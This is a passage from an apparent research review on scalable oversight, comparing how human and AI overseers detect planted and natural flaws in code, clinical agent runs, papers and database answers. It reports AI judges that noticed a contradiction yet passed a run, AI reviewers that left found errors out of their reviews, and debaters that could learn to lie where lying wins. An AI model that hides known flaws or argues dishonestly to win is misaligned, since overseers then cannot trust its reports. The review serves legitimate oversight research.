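The critiques did not significantly help the contractors, whose accuracy fell markedly as the problems got harder. The critic also missed most of the bugs. McAleese and colleagues suspected an imbalance in computing effort, since finding the solutions had taken many attempts and the critic had only one.

The two results are compatible if the contest problems were too hard for that critic, but the tests also differed in other ways. The inserted-bug test scored the critiques directly, whereas in the contest test a person had to read two critiques and act on them. Guessing between two solutions is also right 50% of the time, so the same improvement in noticing bugs raises accuracy by roughly half as many points. McAleese and colleagues did see a small gain in their plot, but it could have been chance.

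*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports a related experiment with AI judges. A strong model solved a problem and argued for its solution, a second copy of that model acted as critic and said whether it agreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. The comparison condition had no critic. The experiment used 976 contest problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, and the score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

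With a critic, the score rose by 14 to 16 points for three of the five pairs of models and hardly changed for the other two. One of the three gained only 7 points with a simpler prompt. The gains came mainly from judges endorsing fewer wrong solutions. Further rounds of argument after the critic's opening statement added no measurable benefit.

Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped only where it was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims for itself. In the two pairs with no gain, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge did much less of its own checking once it had a critique to read. Five pairs are too few to establish that these conditions explain the gain, and the three pairs that benefited were also the most capable.

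On this account, an aid helps most in the middle of the range, as in the table above, though for a different reason. The overseer doesn't need help with easy flaws, and the critic can't detect the hardest ones either. The 2024 contest problems may have been too hard for the critic of the time. A stronger critic would shift the range where help is useful towards harder problems, so a report of a null result for an aid should state how difficult the material was and which critic was used.

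### Two explanations for a falling curve

Recchia and colleagues point out two possible explanations when the judge of a debate between two AI models is less accurate on harder questions. The judge may struggle more, without making systematic mistakes that reward dishonesty. Or arguing for the truth may become less of an advantage as questions get harder, so that debaters on both sides increasingly argue for wrong or doubtful claims.

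The same accuracy can arise in two ways. Suppose a judge reaches the right answer in 90% of debates on easy questions and 65% on hard ones. The honest debater might have a 65% chance of winning on every hard question. Telling the truth would then always be the better strategy, and training debaters to win would still push them towards honesty, but more slowly. Or the honest debater might always win on 65 of every 100 hard questions and always lose on the other 35, because the wrong answer to those has a simple and appealing argument. A debater that can recognise those 35 questions does best by lying on them, so training it to win would teach it to lie on them.

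Pooling several judgements can make a judge more accurate if its mistakes are scattered. It doesn't help if the judge reliably falls for a certain kind of argument, because the pooled judgements will all share the same mistake.

Researchers can tell these explanations apart when they know what the flaws are. Recchia and colleagues' datasets include expert notes on what is wrong with each flawed solution, so researchers can check whether a winning debater pointed to the real flaw or persuaded the judge with a bad argument. An answer key for planted flaws allows the same check. If judges reject flawed solutions less often at harder levels, but still reject them for the right reason, struggling is the better explanation. If a growing share of the winning arguments are about problems that don't exist, dishonesty has probably become a winning strategy.

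Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, propose measuring the incentive directly with an "agent score difference", which captures how far an oversight method favours truth-telling over deception. As difficulty rises, such a measure could stay clearly positive while accuracy falls, which would suggest that the judge is struggling, or it could shrink towards zero.

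The judges that stopped checking in the study by Elasky and colleagues took the critic's word, so they would presumably accept a false objection as readily as a true one. The study didn't test this, because its critics gave their own view rather than defending an assigned false position.

### Past the hardest level tested

Extending the curve to flaws subtler than any in the test is risky, though these are often the flaws that worry people most. For example, the two curves that were within a point of each other at levels 1, 2 and 3 diverge by level 5, where the first predicts that the overseer will catch 5.2% of flaws and the second predicts 0.5%. The measured rates give no reason to prefer either curve.

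Extending a curve from the easier levels is no safer. A straight line through overseer A's detection rates on obvious and moderate flaws (0.98 and 0.80) predicts a rate of 0.62 on subtle ones. An S-shaped curve that assumes no lucky hits or lapses predicts 0.25. The true rate was 0.20, so the S-shaped curve came close, but two points aren't enough to determine which shape to use.

Neither shape would have predicted one result in the peer-review data. In machine-learning papers, reviewers caught 81% of blatant general errors and 45% of clear ones. A straight line through those rates predicts about 10% for subtle errors, but reviewers caught 71%, because the subtle errors were mostly typos. A prediction could just as easily be too high if the harder flaws require something the easier ones did not, such as a document the overseer can't open or a kind of knowledge it lacks. Detection could then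 drop suddenly, which the formula's smooth curve can't represent.

Applying detection curves to new material is also extrapolation. Zubeldia and colleagues used only papers of up to 20 pages, so their curves don't cover the 200-page submission that a drug regulator might have to read. They also planted only errors that a reviewer could locate and check objectively, and left out weaknesses such as missing experiments.

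If the harder flaws are the ones that matter, the experimenter has to write some and test the overseer on them. If that isn't possible, it seems better to report the detection rate at the hardest level tested, with examples of flaws at that level, than to give a fitted rate for flaws that nobody has planted.

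## Are serious flaws caught more often

An overseer's average detection rate doesn't show whether the flaws it misses are tolerable, like typos, or dangerous, like overdoses, so some studies split their results by severity. The tests by Song and by Zubeldia and colleagues don't establish whether severity itself affects detection, because Song didn't label flaws for subtlety and the "severity" levels in the other test run from subtle to blatant.

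A miss can also be a failure to notice a serious flaw, to judge it serious, or to act on that judgement, for example by rejecting the work.

chance of stopping a serious flaw = chance of noticing it × chance of rating it serious once noticed × chance of acting once it has rated it serious

An overseer that manages each step 80% of the time stops only about half of the serious flaws (0.8³ ≈ 0.51).

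In the invented trial report, a reviewer might skip the footnote about the 60 excluded patients, or read it and think the exclusions were routine. A reviewer might also see that the exclusions invalidate the result, but put this twelfth in a list of fifteen comments and recommend approval. The drug gets its licence in all three cases, but the remedies differ. More time would help a reviewer who skipped the footnote, and training in trial methods would help one who misread it, but neither would help one who understood the problem and gave it so little prominence.

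### Faulty orders in hospital records

Ghafouri graded each planted fault by the harm it could do. The study took 193 correct runs, in which an AI agent looked up patient records and placed orders, and made 416 faulty copies with one fault each. Of the correct runs, 137 came from real agents and 56 from scripts.

Fixed rules put each fault in one of four tiers, modelled on a standard index of medication errors:

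- **Tier 0:** a lapse in procedure with no plausible effect on the patient.
- **Tier 1:** the fault reaches the patient but causes no harm, or only a need for monitoring.
- **Tier 2:** temporary harm that needs treatment.
- **Tier 3:** permanent harm, life-sustaining treatment or death.

The rules assign tiers based on the kind of fault, the task and the patient's laboratory results. Failing to order magnesium is tier 3 if the patient's level is below 1.0 mg/dL. A dose ten times too high is tier 3, and a dose ten times too low is tier 2. No clinician reviewed the tiers.

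Six AI judges with downloadable weights then assessed every run under eight combinations of evidence and instructions. The table shows the four conditions in which the judges had to examine each step for errors. Each row adds to the evidence in the row above.

| What the judges saw | Discrimination, answer unchanged by the fault | Discrimination, answer changed | Correct runs flagged | Tier 3 faults missed |
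|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% | 21% |
| + the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% | 0% |
| + the record system's replies | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% | 3% |
| + the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% | 6% |

With the full record, paired discrimination over all faults was 0.75. The judges in the second row missed no tier 3 faults but flagged 39% of the correct runs.

The agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it reduced detection of misreported values by 0.18. Perhaps the judges accepted the agent's explanation without checking it, but the study doesn't test this.

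Detection rates varied widely between kinds of fault. These are the six judges' average rates with the full record, alongside those of a rule-based checker.

| Fault | Number | Possible tiers | Judges | Rule-based checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 1–3 | 98% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 2–3 | 93% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 1–2 | 99% | 30% |
| Order that ignores a laboratory result | 60 | 0–3 | 78% | 100% |
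| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 1–2 | 95% | 100% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 1–2 | 49% | 70% |
| Order reported but never placed | 60 | 1–3 | 80% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 1–3 | 95% | 0% |

The judges' 95% detection rate for skipped checks overstates how well they distinguished faulty runs from clean ones. Their discrimination on those faults was at most 0.74, so they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the matching clean runs. The benchmark's own grader accepted all 38 runs with a skipped check. The checker, a majority of the judges, or both flagged 97% of faults.

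### Most of the dangerous faults were dose errors

Judges with the full record did better on tier 3 faults than on the rest, by 0.16 in paired discrimination (95% interval 0.07 to 0.24). The paper reports a p-value of 0.993 for this result, probably from a one-sided test for the opposite effect.

But tier 3 contained only 12 faults. Nine were tenfold overdoses, two were orders that ignored a laboratory result, and one was a wrong code. Judges catch dose errors easily anyway. Ghafouri also warns against drawing broad conclusions from so few cases.

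Fault type confounds this comparison because it helps determine the tier under the rules and also affects how easily a judge can see the fault. A number ten times too large stands out, but a judge has to compare a misreported value with a reply elsewhere in the record to notice it.

The published rates allow a rough estimate of how much this matters. If severity had no effect and the judges caught each kind of fault at its average rate, they would catch about 91% of a set with the same mix of faults as tier 3 and about 84% of the remaining faults. They actually caught 94% of tier 3 and about 84% of the rest. The kinds of fault in tier 3 therefore explain roughly six points of the ten-point gap. This estimate uses only detection rates, so it doesn't account exactly for the 0.16, which is calculated by also subtracting alarms on clean runs.

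The dose errors offer a fairer comparison because the same edit produced flaws in two severity tiers. Nine were overdoses (tier 3) and nine were underdoses (tier 2), and six judges gave 54 verdicts on each kind. The 93% detection rate over all 108 verdicts implies eight misses. Four were on overdoses, so the other four were on underdoses. The judges caught the more severe error no more often than the milder one, but nine flaws of each kind are too few to rule out a modest difference.

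MedGemma 27B, a model tuned for medicine, missed four of the nine overdoses. Gemma 3 27B, the general-purpose model of the same size, missed none, and neither did the other four judges. The pooled 94% therefore obscures the fact that one judge missed nearly half of the potentially fatal doses, and a hospital might have been most inclined to choose that judge.

### Major and minor errors in medical manuscripts

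Medical journals ran similar tests on human reviewers in the 1990s and 2000s. Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ) had accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Martyn (2011), in *Peer review*, recalled that a few reviewers had found four or five of the weaknesses and that "quite a lot" had found none. The trial did not grade the weaknesses by severity.

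For *Who reviews the reviewers?*, Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998) wrote up a fictitious trial of a migraine treatment, planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it, and sent it to the reviewers of an emergency-medicine journal. Of those who replied, 199 recommended what to do with the paper.

| Recommendation | Reviewers | Major errors found | Minor errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 117 | 39% | 25% |
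| Revise | 67 | 30% | 22% |
| Accept | 15 | 17% | 12% |

Overall, the reviewers found about 34% of the major errors and 23% of the minor ones. But the two groups contained different errors, so the confounding in the clinical study could affect this comparison too. Reviewers may also have noticed minor errors and thought them not worth mentioning.

The largest of these experiments shows how much detection can vary between errors of the same grade. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) recruited 609 BMJ reviewers to test whether training helps. They planted nine major and five minor errors in each of three published reports of randomised trials, then sent the reports to the reviewers one at a time, several months apart. Unlike most of Godlee's reviewers, these reviewers knew the papers were part of a study.

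In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, the fuller analysis by Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about 30%. They most often found biased randomisation, a flawed method of assigning patients to groups. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had spotted it. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the context of the study. All of these errors were classed as major, so severity can't explain why reviewers caught some more often than others.

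Reviewers differed too. *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on peer review, gives a standard deviation of 1.9 for the number of major errors found in the first paper. If all reviewers had the same chance of finding each error, independently of the others, the standard deviation would have been at most about 1.4.

Some of that spread may come from reviewers who stopped early. Schroter and colleagues raised this possibility in 2004, since a reviewer who has found enough flaws to reject a paper has little reason to keep looking. One reviewer from a BMJ test with eight planted errors described stopping early in a letter to Times Higher Education. The reviewer had listed three fatal flaws, told the editors that the paper would probably never be publishable and offered a fuller review if they wanted one. This reviewer scored three out of eight, although the report was complete as advice to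 an editor.

In the 2004 trial, each paper had nine major errors and should have been rejected. On the second paper, untrained reviewers found an average of only 2.13 of them, yet 76% recommended rejection. Reviewers who had completed a self-taught training package found 3.14, and 92% recommended rejection. One major error is enough to justify rejection, so reviewers can make the right recommendation even if they miss most of the errors. But if a paper had only one major error, a reviewer who missed it would have no other reason to reject the paper.

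### The same edit with different consequences

To test whether severity itself affects detection, an experimenter has to make the same kind of edit at the same place and vary only the consequences. Ghafouri's rules suggest one such pair of runs. Both omit the magnesium order, but one patient's level is 0.9 mg/dL and the other's is 1.4, a level at which the omission is less dangerous.

The next table shows what such a test might find, with invented detection rates.

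| Edit | Mild consequence | Severe consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold dose error | 93% | 94% |
| Misreported value | 48% | 62% |

Severe dose errors were caught one percentage point more often than mild ones, and severe misreported values 14 points more often. If the experimenter had not balanced the kinds of edit across severity levels, so that 90% of the severe flaws were dose errors and 90% of the mild ones were misreported values, the pooled detection rates would be about 91% and 53%. Nearly all of that 38-point gap would come from the kind of edit.

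In the magnesium example, a level of 0.9 may stand out because it is so low, which would make the omission easier to see as well as more serious. An experimenter can avoid this by changing only the stated use of the work. The experimenter tells one group of overseers that a regulator will rely on the trial report to license the drug, and the other that a historian wants a list of the hospitals that took part. Any difference in detection must then come from how hard the overseers look or what they choose to report.

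EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a similar experiment that Emerson and colleagues ran on human reviewers. Two versions of a fabricated trial contained the same planted errors and differed only in whether the treatment worked. According to Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions*, the 210 reviewers, from two orthopaedics journals, found an average of 0.85 errors when the trial showed no difference and 0.41 when it showed a benefit. They also scored the methods section higher in the version with a benefit (8.24 against 7.53), although the text was identical.

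Errors in a positive trial are arguably more dangerous, since doctors may adopt the treatment. If so, reviewers were worse at catching errors where the errors mattered more. But Emerson and colleagues meant to vary how welcome the result was, not how much harm an error could do, so this isn't a clean test of severity.

Another approach is to measure a flaw's effect instead of grading it. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026), an AI auditor looked for planted flaws in models that predict death or disability, using only the models' answers to its queries. One kind of flaw reversed the effect of a single patient characteristic. The table shows three of the eight reversals, with the average change converted from log-odds to a multiple of the odds.

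| Reversed characteristic | Patients whose prediction changed | Typical change in their odds | Audits that found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconsciousness | 1% | 47-fold | 3 of 3 |
| Atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) | 24% | 1.9-fold | 3 of 3 |
| A disorder of spatial perception | 18% | 1.8-fold | 0 of 3 |

The auditor also found the other five reversals every time. Measuring effects avoids arguments over labels, but it doesn't settle which flaw is worst. The reversal for unconsciousness is catastrophic for a few patients, while the one for spatial perception slightly harms many. Severity is also still confounded with ease of detection, since a reversal that changes the odds 47-fold is much easier to detect by querying the model.

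### Noticing a flaw and letting it pass

The judges in the clinical study did worst on misreported values, where the agent states a figure that contradicts the record. All 18 tier 2 or 3 faults that most judges missed were of this kind. Ghafouri read the explanations for 40 "safe" verdicts and found nine in which the judge acknowledged the contradiction but still passed the run.

More evidence or a more careful reading would not have changed those nine verdicts, but they may not all have been wrong. Some misreported values are tier 1, which by definition causes no harm, and a judge that takes "unsafe" to mean "likely to hurt the patient" could reasonably call such a run safe. The mistake would then be partly in the question, which doesn't distinguish "contains an error" from "is unsafe".

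AI reviewers of scientific papers also sometimes leave out errors they have found. Fang and colleagues looked into the planted errors missing from their reviewer's final review and found that it had identified some of them in its working log.

Instructions can greatly affect whether a model reports a flaw. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) tested eight AI models on writing court rulings in cases where a lawyer's submission contained a planted error and the correct record was available. The models adopted the error in only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings, but with an ordinary prompt they named and corrected it in only 9%. When the prompt stated that they had a duty to do so, the rate rose to 25%. Claude Opus 5 went from 53% to 84%, and two of the eight models did not change at all. Silently avoiding an error is enough for a good ruling, but an overseer that does this leaves everyone else unaware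 of the problem. The models may also have remembered some of the cases instead of checking the record, so the low adoption rate doesn't prove that they noticed the error.

An overseer can also detect a fault but misidentify it. One of Mohammadi's judges flagged 257 of 300 faulty customer-support runs (86%) but named the wrong type of fault in 74 of them, so it correctly identified only 61% of the faults. A judge that mistakes one fault for another will often misjudge its severity as well.

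A stricter scoring rule can separate noticing a problem from identifying it correctly. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tests whether AI judges notice that an answer cites a document that a newer one has replaced. The judge must name the document and pick a reason from a fixed list, and it gets credit only if the reason is right. A judge that marks the citation as a "content error" has detected a problem, but someone following that label would check the wording instead of citing the newer document.

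### Scoring the judgement of severity

None of these rules tests whether the overseer can tell a serious flaw from a trivial one. To test that, the experimenter has to ask the overseer, using flaws whose seriousness is already clear. *Tampered ML* has people check whether its planted flaws are serious. They see a published experiment design beside a version with a planted flaw, without being told which is which, and choose the sounder one. They then learn what the flaw was and rate it as valid, ambiguous or invalid. A flaw counts as valid only if it is serious enough to make the original clearly better.

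The overseer can then review the flawed version alone, list every problem it finds and sort the problems into critical, notable and minor. It gets credit only if it lists the planted flaw as critical or notable. An overseer that mentions the 60 excluded patients under "minor" would get no credit, although this would count as a success in an ordinary detection rate.

An overseer could cheat by calling everything critical. With twenty "critical" complaints, it would score at least as well as one that picked out the three that mattered. Limiting the number of critical complaints would help, as would planting minor flaws alongside the serious ones and checking how the overseer ranks each pair of one serious and one minor flaw. It scores 1 if it rates the serious flaw higher and 0.5 for a tie. An overseer that rates everything as critical would then average 0.5, the same as one that guesses.

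Rankings like this cover only the pairs in which the overseer noticed both flaws, so an overseer that notices very few flaws could still score highly by ranking those few correctly. The detection rate therefore has to appear beside the rankings.

Asking for severity ratings may also change how the overseer behaves, just as stating a duty changed how often the models corrected a lawyer's error. An overseer that rates flaws well on request might ignore their severity when asked only to review a document. The test therefore needs a second condition, in which the overseer gets the instructions it will have in real use and decides only whether to approve or reject the work.

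## Whether planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones

A hospital that plans to use an AI overseer wants to know how many of the errors in its own records the overseer will catch. A planted-flaw test can estimate this only if the planted flaws are about as hard to find as the natural ones. Suppose 1,000 records a year contain a serious error and the overseer catches 90% of planted errors. The hospital would expect the overseer to miss 100 of those records, but if it catches only 70% of natural errors, it will miss 300.

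Researchers can check whether planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones by giving the same overseer both kinds. But they can only use real flaws that someone has already found, and how people found them affects how hard they are to find again.

### Real and planted bugs in the same 42 chip designs

Mahmud's set of Verilog modules allows the cleanest comparison of real and planted bugs. A simulation identified the code-writing models' mistakes, so the set could include bugs that a reader would miss. A second set contains correct modules with one small planted change, such as a swapped operator or a constant that is off by one. For 42 designs, Mahmud could compare a real bug and a planted bug with the same correct version.

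The same twelve AI models judged each module, which gave 504 verdicts on real bugs and 504 on planted ones. The models missed 28 of the real bugs (5.6%) and 9 of the planted ones (1.8%). They wrongly rejected the correct modules 22.0% of the time in one condition and 20.6% in the other. Those modules were identical in both, so the difference is probably variation between runs.

Ten of the twelve models missed fewer planted bugs than real ones, one missed equally many and one missed more. The weakest, Llama 3.3 70B, made 9 of the 28 misses on real bugs and 4 of the 9 on planted ones. Without it, the miss rates are 4.1% for real bugs and 1.1% for planted ones, so the gap doesn't depend on one poor reviewer. Wrong labels don't explain the gap either, because Mahmud had already removed the six mislabelled modules, all of which were in the set of real bugs.

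The evidence is still thin. The twelve models judged the same 42 designs, so a few especially confusing modules could account for much of the gap. The real bugs came from one family of code-writing models, and the modules were short. A verdict also counted as a catch even if the reason was wrong. Across all 114 faulty modules in the main set, Llama flagged 74% but named the defect in only 41%. Mahmud did not check the reasons given for planted bugs, so it is unclear whether requiring a correct reason would widen the gap.

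Mahmud suggests that a single changed operator stands out, whereas a model that gets a design wrong surrounds the mistake with code that looks right. An example in *Automated Customized Bug-Benchmark Generation* (Kashyap, Ruchti and colleagues, 2019) supports the idea that surrounding code can hide a bug. The Clang Static Analyzer, which looks for bugs in source code without running it, warned about a null-pointer bug in a four-line example but missed the same kind of bug after the researchers inserted it into grep, a widely used search program.

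Reviewers may also find planted bugs by remembering the original code. The bugs were inserted into published reference solutions, and a model that saw a solution in training might notice the altered line. Mahmud acknowledges that the solutions may be in the training data but didn't test whether this made the planted bugs easier to find.

The miss rate also depended on the type of edit. The models made ten misses on the full set of 50 planted bugs, six of them on modules where the edit had swapped the two outcomes of a conditional expression. They missed 5.0% of those bugs, nearly the same rate as for real bugs, but none of the bugs made by swapping "and" with "or". An experimenter who planted only swapped conditionals might have found almost no gap between planted and real bugs.

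Software testers have long argued that small edits should be enough when planting flaws. *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a textbook chapter, describes two hypotheses behind this argument. The first is that competent programmers write programs that differ only slightly from correct ones, and the second is that tests that detect simple faults will also detect complex ones. The second hypothesis concerns tests that run the program, where a swapped operator and a deep misunderstanding can both produce wrong output. The hypothesis is much less plausible for an overseer who only reads the work, since a reader can spot an odd operator without understanding the design.

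Planted bugs might still show which overseer is better, even if they exaggerate how good each one is. The models' ranking by overall accuracy hardly changed between Mahmud's two sets. However, the models erred mostly by rejecting the correct modules, which are the same in both sets, so the rankings were bound to be similar. Apart from Llama, no model missed more than three of the 42 real bugs, which is too few to rank the models on misses alone.

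### Planted database errors and the system's own mistakes

The gap can be much larger when the planted errors are ones the overseer's designers anticipated. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, audited an automatic check on a database assistant. The assistant uses GPT-5.1 to turn a question into a query in SQL, a database language, and explains the result in words. The check's score then determines whether the user sees the answer, sees it with a warning or doesn't see it.

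Venkat and Anjali planted eight kinds of error, 60 of each, in correct answers. When an error changed the query, they ran the new query and had the model rewrite its answer to match, so the text would not give the error away. Fixed rules look for four of the eight kinds, such as a table that does not exist or a number that is not in the results. The score withheld all 240 answers with those four kinds of error.

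An AI judge looks for the other four kinds. The table shows how often answers with each of these errors were withheld because of their scores, and how often the same answers were withheld before they were altered. The last row compares the assistant's own wrong answers with its right ones.

| Error | Withheld with the error | Withheld without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong time window | 90.0% | 41.7% | 48 points |
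| Wrong calculation, such as a total instead of an average | 75.0% | 38.3% | 37 points |
| Question misread | 75.0% | 33.3% | 42 points |
| Question only partly answered | 70.0% | 33.3% | 37 points |
| The assistant's own mistakes | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8 points |

The score withheld 70% to 90% of the planted errors in the table and 43.7% of the assistant's 410 naturally wrong answers. These rates are not directly comparable, because the designers had built a check for each planted error, while the natural errors were whatever mistakes the assistant made. The planted rates are also inflated, because the score was already withholding at least a third of the unaltered answers.

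The differences in the last column allow for this, and they make the score look even worse at catching natural errors. They are still not fully comparable, because the planted errors are in answers to questions the assistant could handle, while its own mistakes are probably on harder questions. On Spider, a second set of database questions, the score withheld 54.8% of the wrong answers and 49.0% of the right ones. This gap of about 6 points is similar, but it is based on only 73 wrong answers.

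Another possible explanation is that some of the "natural errors" were right answers. GPT-5.4 labelled the answers right or wrong, and when Venkat and Anjali rebuilt and reran the labelling procedure, 114 answers moved from wrong to right and 18 moved the other way. If 114 of the 410 wrong answers were really right, and the score withheld them as often as other right answers, it would have withheld about 47% of the truly wrong ones instead of 43.7%. Bad labels can therefore explain only a little of the gap.

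The better explanation is that the assistant rarely makes the mistakes that the rules catch. It almost never invents a table, so catching every invented table hardly matters in practice. Venkat and Anjali give an example of a more typical failure, where the assistant is asked how many sites in one state hold a certain chemical. Its query counts the rows that name the state and returns 2, but the right answer is 213. The query misses the other sites because the organisation stopped filling in the state column years ago. The rules don't catch this error because the table exists and the number the assistant reports matches the query result.

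### Fifty known bugs that eight tools missed

*Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2021), an older study of software security, found the largest gap between planted and real flaws. It tested eight fuzzers, programs that feed altered inputs to other software until it crashes. Most of the planted bugs came from LAVA, which inserts bugs into programs automatically.

The fuzzers together found 828 of 978 planted bugs in 16 altered programs. Of the 150 they missed, 96 were in a single image decoder and may have been impossible to trigger. The programs also contained at least 50 publicly reported natural bugs. The fuzzers found none of these, although the study used 733,000 hours of processor time.

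Bundt and colleagues traced much of the difference to where the bugs were. LAVA tracks how a program processes an ordinary input and plants bugs along that path, so that it can prove each bug is reachable. In the three programs with known natural bugs, 172 of the 204 planted bugs were at most one step away from code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. Two natural bugs in one of those programs, which identifies file types, were at least two functions away from such code. In SQLite, a database program, the fuzzers never reached 34% of the code that the known natural bugs run through.

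Because each planted flaw had to be provably real, the flaws tended to end up in places where they were easy to find. *FLAWS* and *Not Search, But Scan* have a similar constraint, since a reader must be able to confirm each inserted error from the paper alone. Natural errors in papers include many that only a specialist or someone with the original data could confirm.

Many of the planted bugs also had a weakness that natural ones usually lack. They trigger when part of the input equals a fixed number that appears in the program. One fuzzer, AFL, found 15 of 861 planted bugs in day-long runs, and 655 when the researchers gave it a list of the constants in each program. Natural bugs usually depend on more complicated conditions, so results from planted bugs alone would exaggerate how much the list helps.

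The score of zero on natural bugs exaggerates the gap. Most of those bugs are visible only with a memory checker, which the researchers had not switched on. The 17 known bugs in tcpdump, a program that analyses network traffic, required command-line options that the experiments did not use. Later versions of two of the fuzzers occasionally found three of the four known bugs in the file-type program, which had also been fuzzed for years, so earlier testers had probably removed its easy bugs.

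### When the planted flaws are harder

When McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT, people had more trouble spotting bugs that contractors had written to get past an AI critic than naturally occurring bugs. A rater had already caught each of the natural bugs.

To see how much this selection matters, suppose a program contains 50 easy bugs, which any reader catches 80% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which any reader catches 20% of the time. Two readers check the program independently, one after the other.

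| Bugs in the set | Easy | Hard | Share the second reader catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the bugs | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Only those the first reader caught | 40 | 10 | 68% |
| Only those the first reader missed | 10 | 40 | 32% |

The second reader is equally skilled in all three rows. A researcher who collects natural flaws from reviewers' past reports gets the result in the middle row, and one who collects the flaws left after heavy testing gets something like the result in the bottom row. The same planted flaws could look harder than the natural ones in the first case and easier in the second.

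OpenAI's data suggests that the raters missed real problems. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one rater had called flawless. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, raters who saw its critique agreed 24% of the time that the answer deserved a substantially lower rating. Without a critique, a second rater marked "flawless" answers down to a similar degree only 6% of the time. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT criticised, and most of the answers were not code. But a set of only the problems that raters reported would leave out errors like these.

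How researchers gathered the planted and real flaws largely explains which set was harder to find in each of the four studies.

| Study | Source of the natural flaws | Source of the planted flaws | Harder to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmud | Modules that failed a simulation | One-change edits to correct modules | Natural |
| Venkat and Anjali | The assistant's wrong answers, as labelled by an AI model | Errors that the checks were built to catch | Natural |
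| Bundt and colleagues | Publicly reported bugs in well-tested programs | Bugs close to code that ordinary inputs reach | Natural |
| McAleese and colleagues | Bugs that a rater had already noticed | Bugs written to get past an AI critic | Planted |

Three results to one is weak evidence that planted flaws are usually easier to find, since gathering the sets differently could have reversed any of these results. The most informative natural flaws are those found without relying on a reader to notice them, as in Mahmud's simulations. Even a simulation, though, finds only the faults that its tests trigger.

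### Estimating how many flaws remain

Software engineers have faced the same question about difficulty since they began using planted flaws. Pfleeger (1998), in *Software Quality*, credits the method, called error seeding, to a 1972 report by Harlan Mills of IBM, who wanted to estimate how many faults remained in a program after testing.

One member of the team plants *S* faults, and the others test the program. They find *s* of the planted faults and *n* natural ones. If testers find planted and natural faults at the same rate, the total number of natural faults, *N*, satisfies:

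n / N = s / S, so N = nS / s

Suppose the team plants 100 faults and the testers find 80 of them, along with 40 natural faults. The estimated total is 40 × 100 / 80 = 50 natural faults, which leaves an estimated 10 to find.

Now suppose the natural faults are harder to find, and the testers find only 40% of them. If the 40 they found are 40% of the total, there are 100 natural faults and 60 remain. The testers' results are the same in both cases, but here the estimated total is wrong by a factor of two and the estimated number of remaining faults by a factor of six.

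Small differences in detection rate matter most when the rates are high. Mahmud's twelve models caught 98.2% of the planted bugs and 94.4% of the real ones. If reviewers with those rates had found 100 real bugs, the estimate from error seeding would be about 2 bugs left, but the true number would be about 6.

Error seeding can also support a claim that no faults remain. Suppose testers find all 10 planted faults and no natural ones. If the program also had one natural fault, as easy to find as the planted ones, the chance of finding it last would be 1 in 11. Pfleeger therefore gives the claim a confidence of 10/11, or 91%, and notes that a contract requiring 98% would need 49 planted faults. But a natural fault much harder to find than the planted ones would probably turn up last whether there were 10 planted faults or 49, so the extra 39 would add little assurance.

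Pfleeger points out that planted faults are hard to make representative, because nobody knows what a program's typical faults are before finding them. Records of past projects help only if those projects were similar. *Fault-Based Testing* calls the assumptions behind estimates based on planted faults "troubling", but says an estimate with known weaknesses is still better than a guess.

### Two reviewers instead of planted flaws

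Pfleeger describes an alternative that needs no planted faults, in which two groups test the same program independently. In one example, group 1 finds 25 faults, group 2 finds 30, and 15 of these are found by both. Group 1 found half of group 2's faults, so it presumably found half of all the faults, which gives an estimated total of 50. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking and releasing the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch.

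Comparing two readers' lists avoids the question of whether planted flaws are realistic, but the estimate is still wrong when some flaws are harder to find than others. In the program with 50 easy and 50 hard bugs, each reader finds 50 on average, and the two lists share about 34, nearly all of them easy. The estimate is 50 × 50 / 34, or about 74 bugs, when there are 100.

*Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York for the US Air Force, explains why the estimate can be too low or too high. If some errors are harder than others for any tester to find, both testers find the easy ones and the estimate is too low. If the testers use different techniques, their lists overlap less and the estimate is too high. Litvak's reviewing systems fit the second case, since they caught partly different errors.

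The report's remedy is to sort the errors by difficulty and estimate each group separately. This is one of its invented examples:

| Difficulty | True number | Found by tester 1 | Found by tester 2 | Found by both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,200 | 400 | 480 | 160 | 1,200 |
| Medium | 600 | 60 | 100 | 10 | 600 |
| Hard | 200 | 40 | 0 | 0 | None |

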